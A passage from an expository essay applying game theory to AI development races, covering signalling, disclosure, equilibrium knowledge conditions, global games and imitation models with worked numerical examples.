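A ceiling also exists with more than two developers, but Fudenberg and Koh prove their results on lags and trust only for two. A developer that stops must wait for every rival to learn of it, because the hazard continues while anyone is still advancing. With four rivals who learn independently, the average wait for the last of them is 2.1 times as long as for one. Trust also becomes harder to sustain with more rivals. If each is 90% likely to be rational, the chance that all four are is 66%.

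Both papers assume that developers agree on the hazard. In the example with a ceiling of 3.5, one developer might instead think the hazard is half as large as the other does. If the more worried developer stops at 3.5, this sceptic will continue alone to about 4.4. The worried developer can foresee this, so it can no longer rely on its rival to stop at the same point. The sceptic behaves like the crazy type for a while, even though it is rational given its beliefs. Developers would therefore need to know each other's views of the hazard as well as each other's actions.

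The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* also depends on the danger ending when everyone stops. If the hazard instead persists at the level the leader has reached, a developer that stops avoids only further increases in risk. The incentive to stop then depends on how fast the hazard is growing, so a severe but constant hazard does not discourage anyone from racing. With a discount rate of 0.1, the ceiling of 3.5 disappears. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of capability can even prolong the race through what Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect, in which developers race longer because they have less of a future to protect.

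They also assume that only the leader creates risk. If a follower's research adds to the risk, its stopping makes the race safer for the developers who continue, and they may race for longer. If developers can restart after stopping, the ceiling no longer holds. Threats to resume racing could sustain a race beyond it or persuade both developers to stop well before it.

The results of *Racing to Ruin* seem to depend less than one might expect on its assumption that reports are never false. Suppose a developer hears that its rival has stopped and doesn't expect better information. Suppose also that if the report is false, the rival will never stop. With the paper's numbers, the developer should stop even if the report is only 5% likely to be true, because a joint stop is worth so much. With the discount rate of 0.3 and hazard of 0.6 used earlier, the report would have to be at least 45% likely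 to be true. False alarms are more dangerous in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. When only the threat of a race sustains pacing, a developer that misreads its rival's capability even once will start a race that never ends.

Developers cannot choose how visible they are in either paper's model. Fudenberg and Koh point out, however, that developers could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's), since this would shorten the lag. In their model such a commitment can only help, because rivals always believe it and it reveals only capability. A real developer would also have to consider what else its rivals might learn.

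## Signalling, disclosure and concealment

Real developers can partly control what their rivals see by announcing a plan, publishing a test score or keeping quiet about a new training method. *Cheap talk* is a statement that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check. A *costly signal* is an action that reveals a developer's type because it would be too expensive for other types to copy. *Verifiable disclosure* is evidence that rivals can check, so a developer can withhold it but not fake it.

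### When talk is informative

Cheap talk is informative only if different types of speaker want the listener to believe different things. In the cluster example, all types want the listener to believe the same thing, so a developer's claim to have low costs gives the listener no information.

Promises to slow down have the same weakness. In the earlier example of racing and pacing, a high-cost developer would willingly keep a promise to pace if it expected its rival to pace too. But a high-cost developer that distrusts its rival and intends to race also does better if the rival paces (4 points instead of 2), as does a low-cost developer (7 instead of 5), so all of them would make the same promise. Hassabis and Amodei may well have meant what they said about slowing down if others did, but a rival can't infer much from their words alone.

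Statements are more credible when nobody has a reason to lie. If two developers want to use the same safety test and don't care which, one can name a test and the other can use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* classes private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but adds that officials who emphasise the same goals over a long period provide some evidence of their government's intentions.

### What makes a signal too expensive to copy

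The standard example of a costly signal comes from Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*. An employer cannot see how productive applicants are, but can see their education. Half of them, say, produce 1 and the rest produce 2. A level of education $y$ costs the less productive applicants $y$ and the more productive ones $y/2$, because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else. Only the more productive applicants will study if

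$$1 > 2-y^* \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2-\frac{y^*}{2} > 1$$

Both conditions hold when $y^*$ is between 1 and 2. The employer's beliefs then prove correct, although education has taught nobody anything useful. Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for people with more ability. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

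Signalling can also be wasteful. If nobody signalled, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. When applicants signal through education, the less productive are paid 1 and the more productive are paid 2, but education costs the more productive at least 0.5, so nobody is better off. An applicant can't avoid this by refusing to study, because the employer would take that as a sign of low productivity.

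For the developers with clusters, being thought low-cost was worth 0.5 to either type. Giving 0.4 to charity would not show which type a developer is, since both would be willing to do it. A whole cluster costs the low-cost type 3 and the high-cost type 7, so visibly buying a tenth of a cluster, with no other use for it, would cost them 0.3 and 0.7. Only the low-cost developer would do so, because 0.7 is more than the 0.5 the high-cost type would gain.

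### Low prices as a signal of low costs

Companies sometimes charge less than the most profitable price to discourage others from entering their market, which economists call *limit pricing*. In *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) pointed out that this makes no sense if the entrant knows everything relevant, because today's price then doesn't affect whether entry would be profitable. But if the entrant doesn't know the established company's costs, a low price can signal that those costs are low.

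The earlier market, in which the price is 20 minus total output and unit costs are 3 or 7, shows how this works if it starts with a single established company. That company's most profitable price is 11.5 if its costs are low and 13.5 if they are high. An entrant with a unit cost of 7 would have to pay 12 to enter. Both companies would then learn each other's costs and compete in quantities. The entrant would earn 9 against a low-cost company and 18.8 against a high-cost one, so it wants to enter only if the established company's costs are high.

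Keeping the entrant out is worth about 23 to either a high-cost or a low-cost company. A company that charges $d$ less than its most profitable price loses $d^2$ in this market. To charge 8.65, a high-cost company would have to cut its price by 4.85 and would lose about 23.5, which is all it could gain. A low-cost company would have to cut its price by only 2.85 and would lose 8.1. A price just below 8.65 therefore proves that the company's costs are low.

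The entrant enters against a high-cost company and stays out against a low-cost one, as it would have if costs were public. The low-cost company has given up 8.1 to prove that its costs are low, which published accounts could have shown, although its customers gain from the lower price.

If the entrant already thinks low costs are more than 69% likely, a high-cost company can charge 11.5 as well, which costs it only 4. The entrant then learns nothing from the price and stays out of a market it would have entered had it known the company's costs were high. Roberts and Milgrom found that when costs are private rather than known to everyone, entry can be less likely, just as likely or even more likely.

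Established companies find it harder to mislead an entrant about costs when several of them know those costs. In Ramey (1991), *Oligopoly Limit Pricing*, every established company knows how high costs are in its industry, and a single entrant sees all their prices. The companies cannot coordinate to deceive the entrant, so they have no reason to distort their prices. By the same reasoning, a newcomer to AI could learn more about the cost of running models from several developers' prices than from one developer's, at least where they all depend on the same chips.

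A low price is weaker evidence of low costs if investors are subsidising it. A high-cost developer whose backers value market share for its own sake gives up less by charging a low price, so its rivals can't be sure that its costs are low.

### Why rivals treat silence as bad news

Evidence that rivals can check doesn't need to be expensive to convince them. Suppose a developer's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and it wants rivals to think it as high as possible. If developers always kept quiet, rivals would assume the average capability of 5, so any developer above 5 would publish proof. Rivals would then assume that a silent developer averaged 2.5, so those between 2.5 and 5 would publish as well. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published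 versions of the argument in 1981.

Being able to prove private information can make a player worse off. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. Without an adviser, the attacker chooses a minor attack, which leaves either type of defender with a payoff of 2. The example then adds an AI adviser that knows the defender's type, can prove it publicly and wants to help. If the defender is strong, the adviser proves it and the attacker stays away, which gives the defender 3. If the adviser is silent, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which gives the defender −10. The defender's average payoff therefore falls from 2 to −3.5. The defender would do better if the adviser could commit to saying nothing,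 but an adviser that knows the defender is strong has an incentive to prove it.

Once outside evaluators can certify developers' capabilities, a developer that refuses to be evaluated could lead its rivals to suspect that it is behind.

This assumes that developers want to look strong. A developer that fears provoking its rivals may prefer to look weak, and rivals should then take its silence as a sign of strength. But weakness is harder to prove than strength, because a developer can leave its best model out of the evidence. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes this point about states, arguing that showing a country has no undisclosed powerful systems might require tracking large amounts of compute within its borders.

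### What stops unravelling

In 1985 Ronald Dye pointed out that a silent company may simply have no evidence to show. If each developer has proof of its capability with probability $p$, those below some level $x$ can hide among the developers that have none. At the cutoff, a developer's capability is exactly what rivals assume about a silent one, which gives

$$x = 10\,\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

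Suppose developers' capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and 75% of developers have proof of theirs. Those with proof withhold it if their capability is below 3.3. Half of the silent developers then have no proof and average 5, while the other half are withholding proof and average 1.7, so rivals assume a silent developer is at the overall average of 3.3. When 99% have proof, only those below 0.9 withhold it. Regular testing gives more developers proof, so rivals can infer more from silence, even if publishing the results is voluntary.

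Publishing may also have a cost. If that cost equals the value of one point of perceived capability, developers with capability below 2 stay silent, because rivals will assume that a silent developer's capability is 1 on average. The direct expense is often trivial. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) gives a price of $120 a page for publishing in *Research Disclosure*, a commercial service that companies use to make findings public.

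Developers usually worry more about giving useful knowledge to a rival. A developer might have to reveal its methods to prove that it can train a model cheaply. In surveys cited by Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), secrecy ranks at or near the top of companies' methods for protecting inventions, ahead of patents.

### Announcing or hiding a breakthrough

In Gill's model, the leader in a research race has an intermediate result, with a quality between 0 and 1, and must decide whether to pay for the final stage. The follower doesn't have an intermediate result yet and can't see the leader's decision. Publishing the result has a small cost, so only a leader that intends to continue would publish. Publication may therefore persuade the follower to quit, but the follower can also use the published result.

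If both companies finish, competition leaves each with a fraction $\alpha$ of its product's value. A follower facing a committed leader should pay the development cost $c$ only if the quality of its own result is at least

$$\frac{2c}{\alpha}-1$$

With $c=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.8$, this is 0.5. If the leader had given up, a follower would need only 0.2.

Now suppose that a follower who reads the leader's result closes half of the gap between them. By publishing, a leader with a result of 0.6 drives out every follower below 0.4, but a leader with 0.9 drives out only those below 0.1, because its result helps followers more. Gill found that when competition is weak and development costs are moderate, leaders abandon poor results, publish promising ones and keep very good ones secret, unless publishing gives the rival very little help. If competition is stronger, the follower may assume that the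 leader will continue whether or not it publishes, so publishing does nothing more to drive the follower out.

Gill connects this with companies that announce products long before launch. Of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, 60% took at least six more months to arrive. But an early announcement can also persuade customers to wait, so the delays alone don't show that companies were trying to deter rivals.

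*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) shows that timing matters too. It models two companies working on a two-stage project, neither of which knows whether the first stage is possible. In the paper's numerical example, both initially think it is 80% likely to be possible. Working on the first stage costs each company 0.8 per unit of time, and if the stage is possible, each solves it at a rate of 1 per unit of time. The first stage is worth 1 and the second 0.2. Work on the second stage is free and succeeds at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. Either company can quit without the other noticing.

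A company that solves the first stage and announces it collects 1, but its rival can then use the solution, so each has an even chance of winning the remaining 0.2. Announcing is worth 1.1 in total. A company that hides its solution gets the full 1.2 if its rival quits or if it completes the second stage before the rival solves the first. If the rival solves the first stage in time, the company can expect only half, or 0.6. Let $q$ be the probability of this. Hiding is worth $1.2-0.6q$, so it is better than announcing when $q$ is below one in six. If the rival will quit after a further time $\tau$ without success,

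$$q = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(1-e^{-1.5\tau}\right)$$

This falls below one in six when less than 0.19 units of time remain.

Companies quit because continued failure makes the first stage look less feasible. In equilibrium they quit at time 0.294, when they still think the stage is about 73% likely to be possible but the expected reward no longer covers the cost. They announce any solution found before time 0.103. They hide any found later, because hearing nothing makes a rival doubt that the stage is possible, which may lead it to quit.

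Secrecy also makes both companies less persistent in this example, because each fears that the other has already succeeded. Together they do 0.588 units of research before giving up, whereas a single company with no competitor would do 0.693. When research costs only 0.2 per unit of time, this fear matters less, and two companies do slightly more research in total than one would.

AI developers seldom leave the race, so the closest equivalent to quitting is probably abandoning a line of research. A developer that hides a successful training method may lead its rivals to conclude that the method doesn't work.

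Hiding a discovery can also prevent a rival from responding well to it. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two companies that can either develop a product with an old technology or look for a faster one. A company that learns that its rival has found the new technology may do best to stop looking and try to finish first with the old one. If it doesn't know, it may waste time by continuing to look.

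In Kim and Poggi's model, a company that discovers the technology can patent it and license it to its rival. Companies do this when the prize for winning is moderate. When the prize is large, they may prefer to keep the technology secret, provided the law gives them a good chance of retaining the right to use it if someone else later patents it. A bigger prize can therefore slow innovation. If a method can't be patented, the company can't earn a licence fee by revealing it.

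### Four ways to promise restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers a state that wants to reassure its rival rather than scare it off. In its model, the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, and an adversary that fears for its survival can start a preventive war. A restrained United States would gain nothing by abusing its advantage, but an aggressive one would gain $V_D$. War brings each side a loss of $c$. Before the adversary decides whether to go to war, the United States can send a signal of size $m$. The paper solves four versions of this game, which differ in when the United States bears the loss from signalling.

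| Signal | When the state pays | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking | A penalty of at least $V_D$ |
| Sunk costs | Immediately, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | Cannot reveal the state's type |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base | Cannot reveal the state's type |
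| Reducible costs | Immediately, with the cost recovered if it keeps its promise | Assets held in escrow | A deposit of at least $V_D$ |

(The troops and the base are standard examples of showing a willingness to fight.)

Suppose war would cost a state 10 and abuse would gain it 50. A restrained state would accept a sunk cost of at most 10 to prevent the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then gain 50 from abuse. An aggressive state would therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept, so the restrained state cannot use one to distinguish itself. Spence's more productive workers could distinguish themselves because the signal cost them less. Here the signal costs both types the same, and the aggressive type gains more from sending it.

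Tying hands and reducible costs work differently. With a penalty of 50 or more, even an aggressive state would leave its advantage unused, so the adversary doesn't need to know the state's type. These signals can reveal the type only if the penalty is at least 60 and an aggressive state would rather fight immediately than leave its advantage unused.

Making the penalty large enough is hard. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state would have less to fear from other countries. Sums that seem huge now might be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. One suggestion is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction, which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Americans could use the chips remotely in the meantime. But an aggressive state with a decisive advantage might be able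 to take them back by force.

A restrained government could also become aggressive, or lose power to an aggressive one. If the adversary would lose 100 from abuse and 10 from war, it should fight when it thinks the chance of such a change is above 10%. This assumes the penalty wouldn't deter an aggressive government. If it would, the change wouldn't matter.

A less conclusive signal can work if the adversary isn't sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage or want to abuse it. With the same numbers, a signal that reduced the perceived chance of abuse from 12% to 9% would be enough to prevent the war.

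Sunk costs can also serve as signals between developers, depending on which type of developer gains more from being believed. In the racing and pacing example, suppose a developer's rival has high costs. If the developer also has high costs and can convince the rival of this, both can pace, and the developer gets 6 instead of 2. A low-cost developer would race anyway, so it would gain only 2 (7 instead of 5) by convincing the rival that its costs were high. Publicly giving up 3 points would therefore be worthwhile only for the high-cost developer, and the rival could tell the two types apart.

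### Scores, spending and safety pledges

Developers' public messages differ in how much it costs to send a false one and in how easily rivals can check.

| Message | Cost of a false message | Can rivals check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score of a released model | Quick embarrassment | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Benchmark score of an unreleased model | Damage to reputation, if the truth comes out | Only through an outside evaluator, or after release |
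| Plan to spend on compute | Little until the contracts are binding | Only in part |
| Chips already bought | The purchase itself | Partly, if the data centre is visible |
| Promise to slow down or run safety tests | Whatever penalty follows a breach | Tests more easily than the absence of secret training |

A benchmark score for a released model is close to verifiable disclosure, even if it overstates what the model can do. Developers choose which scores to publish, so rivals have some reason to assume the worst about a missing score. But there are many benchmarks, and the developer may not have run that one, which is why unravelling stops in Dye's account. A published score also shows rivals that a result is possible, and in Song and Zhao's model that knowledge can keep them in the race.

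Spending is a signal only once the developer can't easily back out. Even then, the amount shows that a developer has low costs only if a high-cost developer would have found it too expensive, and a high-cost developer with generous investors might be able to afford it. Safety spending has the same problem, as do a state's sunk costs. It distinguishes cautious developers from reckless ones only if the cautious ones gain more from being trusted or can do the safety work more cheaply.

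A pledge to slow down is cheap talk unless a developer would be penalised for breaking it. Customers might leave, staff might resign, or a court might enforce a contract. These penalties make the pledge credible only if they exceed what the developer would gain by racing, and that gain may be largest near the end of the race, when the pledge matters most.

Companies often disclose information to reach people other than their rivals. The business school publication IESE Insight describes research on companies that lost analyst coverage when brokerages merged or closed. The companies responded by publishing more scientific papers, which brought more news coverage and more searches for the companies in financial databases. They were apparently trying to reach investors, but competitors could read the papers too.

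A developer raising money wants investors to believe that it is close to a breakthrough. If rivals believe this too, they may decide that the race is closer than they thought and take fewer precautions, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A price cut can also be ambiguous, because rivals have to work out whether the developer's costs have fallen or its investors are covering a loss.

Having investors can make a developer's claims more credible, because misleading them may lead to lawsuits. It also gives a developer that is falling behind a strong reason to exaggerate where it legally can, since it may need the money most. A rival therefore has to judge why a developer made an announcement as well as whether it is true.

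## What developers must know for an equilibrium prediction to hold

In every equilibrium described so far, each developer correctly expects what its rivals will do or, if costs are private, what each type of rival will do. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out how much players have to know for this to happen. In their terms, a player's *conjecture* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the other players' actions. A player is rational if it maximises its expected payoff given its conjecture, and it knows that something is true if it assigns that a probability of 1.

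In the simplest case, every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Their choices then form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to the others. A developer that knows its rival will pause doesn't need to know the rival's costs, and can even believe the rival is irrational. But developers that choose at the same time seldom know each other's choices, so the main results are about their conjectures, or beliefs about what the others will do.

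### When conjectures form an equilibrium

Two players' conjectures about each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium if the players' payoffs, their rationality, and the conjectures themselves are mutual knowledge. None of these needs to be common knowledge.

In the example of racing and pacing, a high-cost developer should pace if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to pace, and race if it thinks this is less than 50% likely. Suppose the first of two high-cost developers thinks its rival is 80% likely to pace. The rival knows this estimate, and knows that the first developer is rational and has high costs, so it is certain that the first will pace. The first developer knows that its rival is certain of this, so it can be certain that the rival will pace too, which contradicts its estimate of 80%. Only three pairs of conjectures avoid such a contradiction: both developers are certain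 that the other will pace, both are certain that the other will race, or both think the chances are exactly even. These match the game's three Nash equilibria.

The theorem is about the developers' expectations, and their actions may still differ. If both think the chances are even, each is indifferent between pacing and racing, so one may pace while the other races.

With three or more players, payoffs and rationality must still be mutual knowledge, but the players also need a common prior and common knowledge of their conjectures. This is partly because two developers might otherwise disagree about what a third will do, but agreement about each developer's choice separately isn't enough either. In an example adapted from Aumann and Brandenburger, two developers each choose between two chip suppliers. One wants to use the same supplier as its rival and the other wants a different one, so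 in equilibrium each chooses at random. A third developer can either take a safe 2 or make an investment that pays 3 if the two choose the same supplier and nothing otherwise. If the choices are independent, the investment is worth 1.5 on average, and the third developer should refuse it. If it believes the choices will match three-quarters of the time, the investment is worth 2.25, and it accepts. All three developers agree that each of the first two is equally likely to choose either supplier, but they are not in equilibrium because the third believes the two choices are correlated.

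Aumann wrote in 1987 that a model must be common knowledge among the players, or the analysis would be incoherent. He and Brandenburger withdrew this claim in 1995. Requiring common knowledge of everything is therefore too strong, but knowing a rival's conjecture is still demanding. Their example, which they didn't want to make too much of, is a car buyer who knows the statistics on customers' bargaining that the salesman relies on, and so knows what he expects of her. Frontier AI developers have no comparable statistics, because there are only a handful of them and their biggest decisions have few precedents. If costs are private, a developer would also have to know what its rival expects it to do for each type the developer might be.

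### What rationality and payoffs rule out

If payoffs and rationality are common knowledge but players' conjectures about each other's play are not, players can predict only that each will choose a *rationalizable* strategy. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the rival will play, where the rival's strategy must also be a best response to some belief, and so on without end. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, introduced the term independently.

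If two developers both have high costs, racing and pacing are both rationalizable for each of them. One can race because it expects its rival to race, while the rival paces because it expects the first to pace. Both reason correctly from mistaken expectations. A low-cost developer's only rationalizable strategy is to race.

The number of developers can matter a lot. Suppose companies choose how much to produce, each unit costs 8, and the price is 20 minus total output. A company with no rivals would produce 6 units, and no company should produce more than that. With two companies, each can work out that its rival will produce at most 6, so it should produce at least 3. Since its rival will also produce at least 3, it should produce at most 4.5, and therefore at least 3.75. Repeating this reasoning narrows the range toward 4 units each, which is the Nash equilibrium.

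With three companies, the equilibrium is 3 units each, but the same reasoning does not lead to it. If a company's two rivals produced 6 each, the price would fall to 8 and the company would do best to produce nothing, whereas if they produced nothing, it would do best to produce 6. Bernheim showed that with three or more companies, any output from zero to the monopoly level is rationalizable. The extreme outputs depend on extreme and perhaps improbable beliefs. Even so, a model of two developers buying compute may make behaviour look much more predictable than it would be with five.

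Players may learn what to expect from each other through something outside the payoffs. Bernheim thought a non-binding agreement could serve this purpose if the players agreed on a Nash equilibrium, since nobody who expected the others to comply would gain by breaking it. Custom can also help, but only if everyone recognises the same one. He borrowed an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people must meet in New York without having arranged where. Two natives go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building, but a native and a tourist who know each other's habits have no obvious meeting place. Developers in different countries could similarly lack an obvious shared answer to which capability should trigger a slowdown.

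### Why many confirmations may not be enough

Developers might try to learn each other's expectations by exchanging messages. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows how this can fail. In its example, two players want to coordinate, but only one learns which of two games they are playing.

Suppose two developers face a 20% chance that advanced AI has a dangerous flaw. If it does, they have the payoffs of two high-cost developers, so each wants to pace if the other will. If it doesn't, they have the payoffs of two low-cost developers, and both should race. Only the first developer can test for the flaw. If it finds the flaw, its computer automatically sends a message to its rival, whose computer confirms receipt. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost.

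If the second developer hears nothing, it thinks a flaw is about 0.25% likely, so it races. Suppose the first developer has found the flaw but receives no confirmation. Either its message was lost (1% probability), or the message arrived and the confirmation was lost (0.99%). Given that no confirmation came, there is a 50.25% chance that the message was lost, in which case the rival will race. Pacing requires at least a 50% chance that the rival will pace, so the first developer races.

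If the second developer received the message and sent a confirmation but heard nothing more, it is again 50.25% likely that its confirmation was lost. In that case the first developer would race, so the second developer races too. The same argument applies after every later message. An average of 99 messages arrive before one is lost, so both developers usually know about the flaw, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. They still both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 6.

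Automatic confirmations cause the trouble in this example, because a developer that doesn't receive one has reason to doubt that its last message arrived. If the first developer could send only one message and expected no reply, it would be 99% sure that its rival had received it, and both developers could pace whenever the message arrived.

Rubinstein presented the result as a paradox, and real developers might well trust each other after a few confirmations. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to more realistic message timing and to groups of three or more players who meet in public but never all together. Many talks between companies and governments take place this way.

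### When each developer makes its own estimate of the danger

In a *global game*, players are unsure of the payoffs, and each privately observes them with a small error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) found that a tiny error can leave only one outcome in a game that would otherwise have several. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the method with an example about two investors. That example fits the racing and pacing table if only its numbers are changed.

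Let $D$ be the danger of racing, measured as the cost to a developer that races. The payoffs are:

| Payoff to the developer choosing | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 6 | 0 |
| Racing | $6-D$ | $4-D$ |

Pacing instead of racing changes a developer's payoff by $D$ if its rival paces and by $D-4$ if its rival races. In the original table, $D$ was 2 for high-cost developers and −1 for low-cost ones, but now both developers have the same $D$. If $D$ is common knowledge, both race when it is below 0 and both pace when it is above 4. Between 0 and 4, it is an equilibrium for both to pace and also for both to race.

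Suppose instead that each developer has its own estimate of $D$, with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5, and that neither has any other information about $D$. If a developer thinks its rival will race with probability $P$, then pacing at an estimate of $x$ gains it

$$x - 4P$$

A developer with an estimate below 0 races whatever it expects its rival to do. A developer with an estimate of 0.5 thinks there is a 24% chance that its rival's estimate is below 0, in which case the rival will race. Even if the rival paces in every other case, pacing instead of racing changes the developer's expected payoff by $0.5 - 4 \times 0.24$, or about −0.46, so it races too. By the same calculation, every developer with an estimate below 0.68 races.

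Each developer knows that its rival can work this out, which makes racing more likely and raises the limit again. The same reasoning from the other end begins with a developer whose estimate is above 4, which always paces:

| Round of reasoning | Certain to race below | Certain to pace above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 2.90 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 1.57 | 2.43 |

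The two limits meet at 2. A developer therefore races if its estimate is below 2 and paces if it is above 2, and no other strategy is consistent with common knowledge of rationality. If the error is a thousandth as large, the limits still meet at 2, but only after more rounds. If the true danger is 1.5 and both developers have measured it almost perfectly, they will almost certainly race and get 2.5 each. They could have paced and got 6 each if the danger had been common knowledge.

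At the threshold, a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to have a higher or a lower estimate, so it expects the rival to pace with even odds. In a symmetric game like this one, the outcome that survives is the *risk-dominant* one, in which each player's action is the best response to a rival that is equally likely to take either action. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that the risk-dominant outcome survives in games with two players and two actions as the error shrinks to zero.

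Morris and Shin point out that players don't need to go through these rounds. A developer that treats its estimate as correct, assumes that its rival is equally likely to pace or race, and chooses accordingly will make exactly the equilibrium choice. This requires developers to know much less than if they had to know each other's conjectures. But the proof that no other outcome is possible still assumes that they know how their rivals' errors are distributed.

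More developers can make restraint harder. Suppose a developer that paces loses 4 unless all its rivals pace. With $n$ developers, one whose estimate of the danger is exactly at the threshold for pacing sees only a $1/n$ chance that all its rivals' estimates are higher, so the threshold is $4(1-1/n)$. With five developers, each paces only if it estimates the danger at more than 3.2.

Any estimates the developers shared with each other would be cheap talk, and each developer has a reason to exaggerate the danger so that its rival paces. Morris and Shin show that with payoffs of this kind, no equilibrium has both players reporting truthfully and achieving the best outcome. A trusted public report that revealed $D$ exactly would make it common knowledge. Both pacing and racing would then be possible again for any danger between 0 and 4, so the report would not guarantee pacing.

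### Wrong beliefs that nobody tests

Even long experience may not correct a developer's beliefs about its rival. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens in play. They may still be wrong about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

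Suppose two high-cost developers meet repeatedly, and in each round the leader chooses first and the follower sees its choice. The follower would match the leader, since it gets 6 instead of 4 by pacing after the leader paces. But the leader thinks the follower will race whatever the leader does. The leader therefore races, the follower races too, and both get 2. The two strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because the leader would get 6 by pacing, but the leader never learns this because everything it sees agrees with its belief.

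The leader would risk little by pacing once to see whether the follower does too. With ten rounds to go, it can expect 20 by always racing. If it paces and the follower also paces, it can get 60 over the ten rounds. If the follower races, the leader gets nothing in that round and 18 from the other nine. Pacing once is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks the follower is at least 5% likely to pace. A leader that feels certain the follower will race will never try it, and neither will one that expects a single bad round to lose it the whole race.

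Fudenberg and Levine (2016) use the idea in *Whither Game Theory?* to explain American monetary policy in the 1960s. In their simplified model, the Federal Reserve gets a payoff of 2 for low unemployment and 1 for low inflation. It believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment, so it chooses high inflation and gets 2. Low inflation would actually have come with low unemployment, for a total of 3, but the Federal Reserve sees no evidence of this while it chooses high inflation. Fudenberg and Levine estimate that the real Federal Reserve took four decades to learn its mistake.

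The Allied atomic bomb project rested partly on an untested belief about a rival. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and scientists in Britain and the United States feared that Germany was well on the way to a bomb. In late 1944, the Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence unit that followed the advancing armies into Europe, found papers in Strasbourg showing that German work was still at an early stage. Germany had not built a working reactor. Until then, the Allies had been unable to judge Germany's progress from their own. This case fits less closely than the others because the Allies were wrong about what Germany was already doing, not about how it would respond to restraint. Correcting the belief did not stop the project, because by then it had other purposes, including the war with Japan.

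Economists have looked for conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium must produce the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. But *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to one of the theorems that Levine and Fudenberg published in 1993.

### Developers that copy success

In evolutionary models of an AI race, developers tend to copy whatever strategy has earned others the most, so successful strategies spread. The developers don't need to form conjectures about their rivals, know their rivals' costs or expectations, or have common knowledge of anything.

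*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) builds on a baseline model by Han and co-authors, in which pairs of developers race to complete $W$ steps and win a prize $B$. Safe developers move at speed 1 and pay a small cost in each round. Unsafe developers pay nothing and move at speed $s$, but with probability $p_r$ a disaster wipes out everything they earned. If the prize is much more valuable than the income along the way, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when $p_r$ is above $1-1/s$, but unsafe development spreads unless $p_r$ is above $1-1/(3s)$. If unsafe developers are 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When $p_r$ is between them, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.

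Suppose the risk is 70% and the prize is worth 100 per round of a safe race. Leaving out the smaller costs and revenues, the average payoffs per round are:

| Payoff to the developer choosing | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 45 | 22.5 |

A developer whose rival is safe does best by being safe too. But if half of all developers are unsafe, the unsafe ones get an average payoff of 33.75 and the safe ones get 25, so others copy the unsafe ones. Being unsafe is risk-dominant, as racing was in the global game when the danger was below 2. Imitation and the global game are very different accounts of how developers choose, but both favour the risk-dominant outcome.

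If the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more, developers may instead be too cautious when the risk is low. Cimpeanu and colleagues also found that unsafe behaviour becomes much less common when a few developers compete with many others while most compete with only a few. A regulator might then influence everyone by persuading the few with many competitors.

Developers in these models do not look ahead. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' version, each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, so it cannot slow down on condition that its rival does, anticipate a new rule, or respond to an announcement. The simulations use 100 to 1,024 developers, far more than there are at the frontier of AI. Imitation also takes many races, while the race to a decisive capability may happen only once. Developers need to know little about each other's reasoning, but they must see who succeeded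 and whether the winner took precautions. Payoffs in the model are averages that already include the risk of disaster, whereas an actual developer might see one reckless winner that was lucky and conclude that precautions are unnecessary.

### The case for equilibrium analysis

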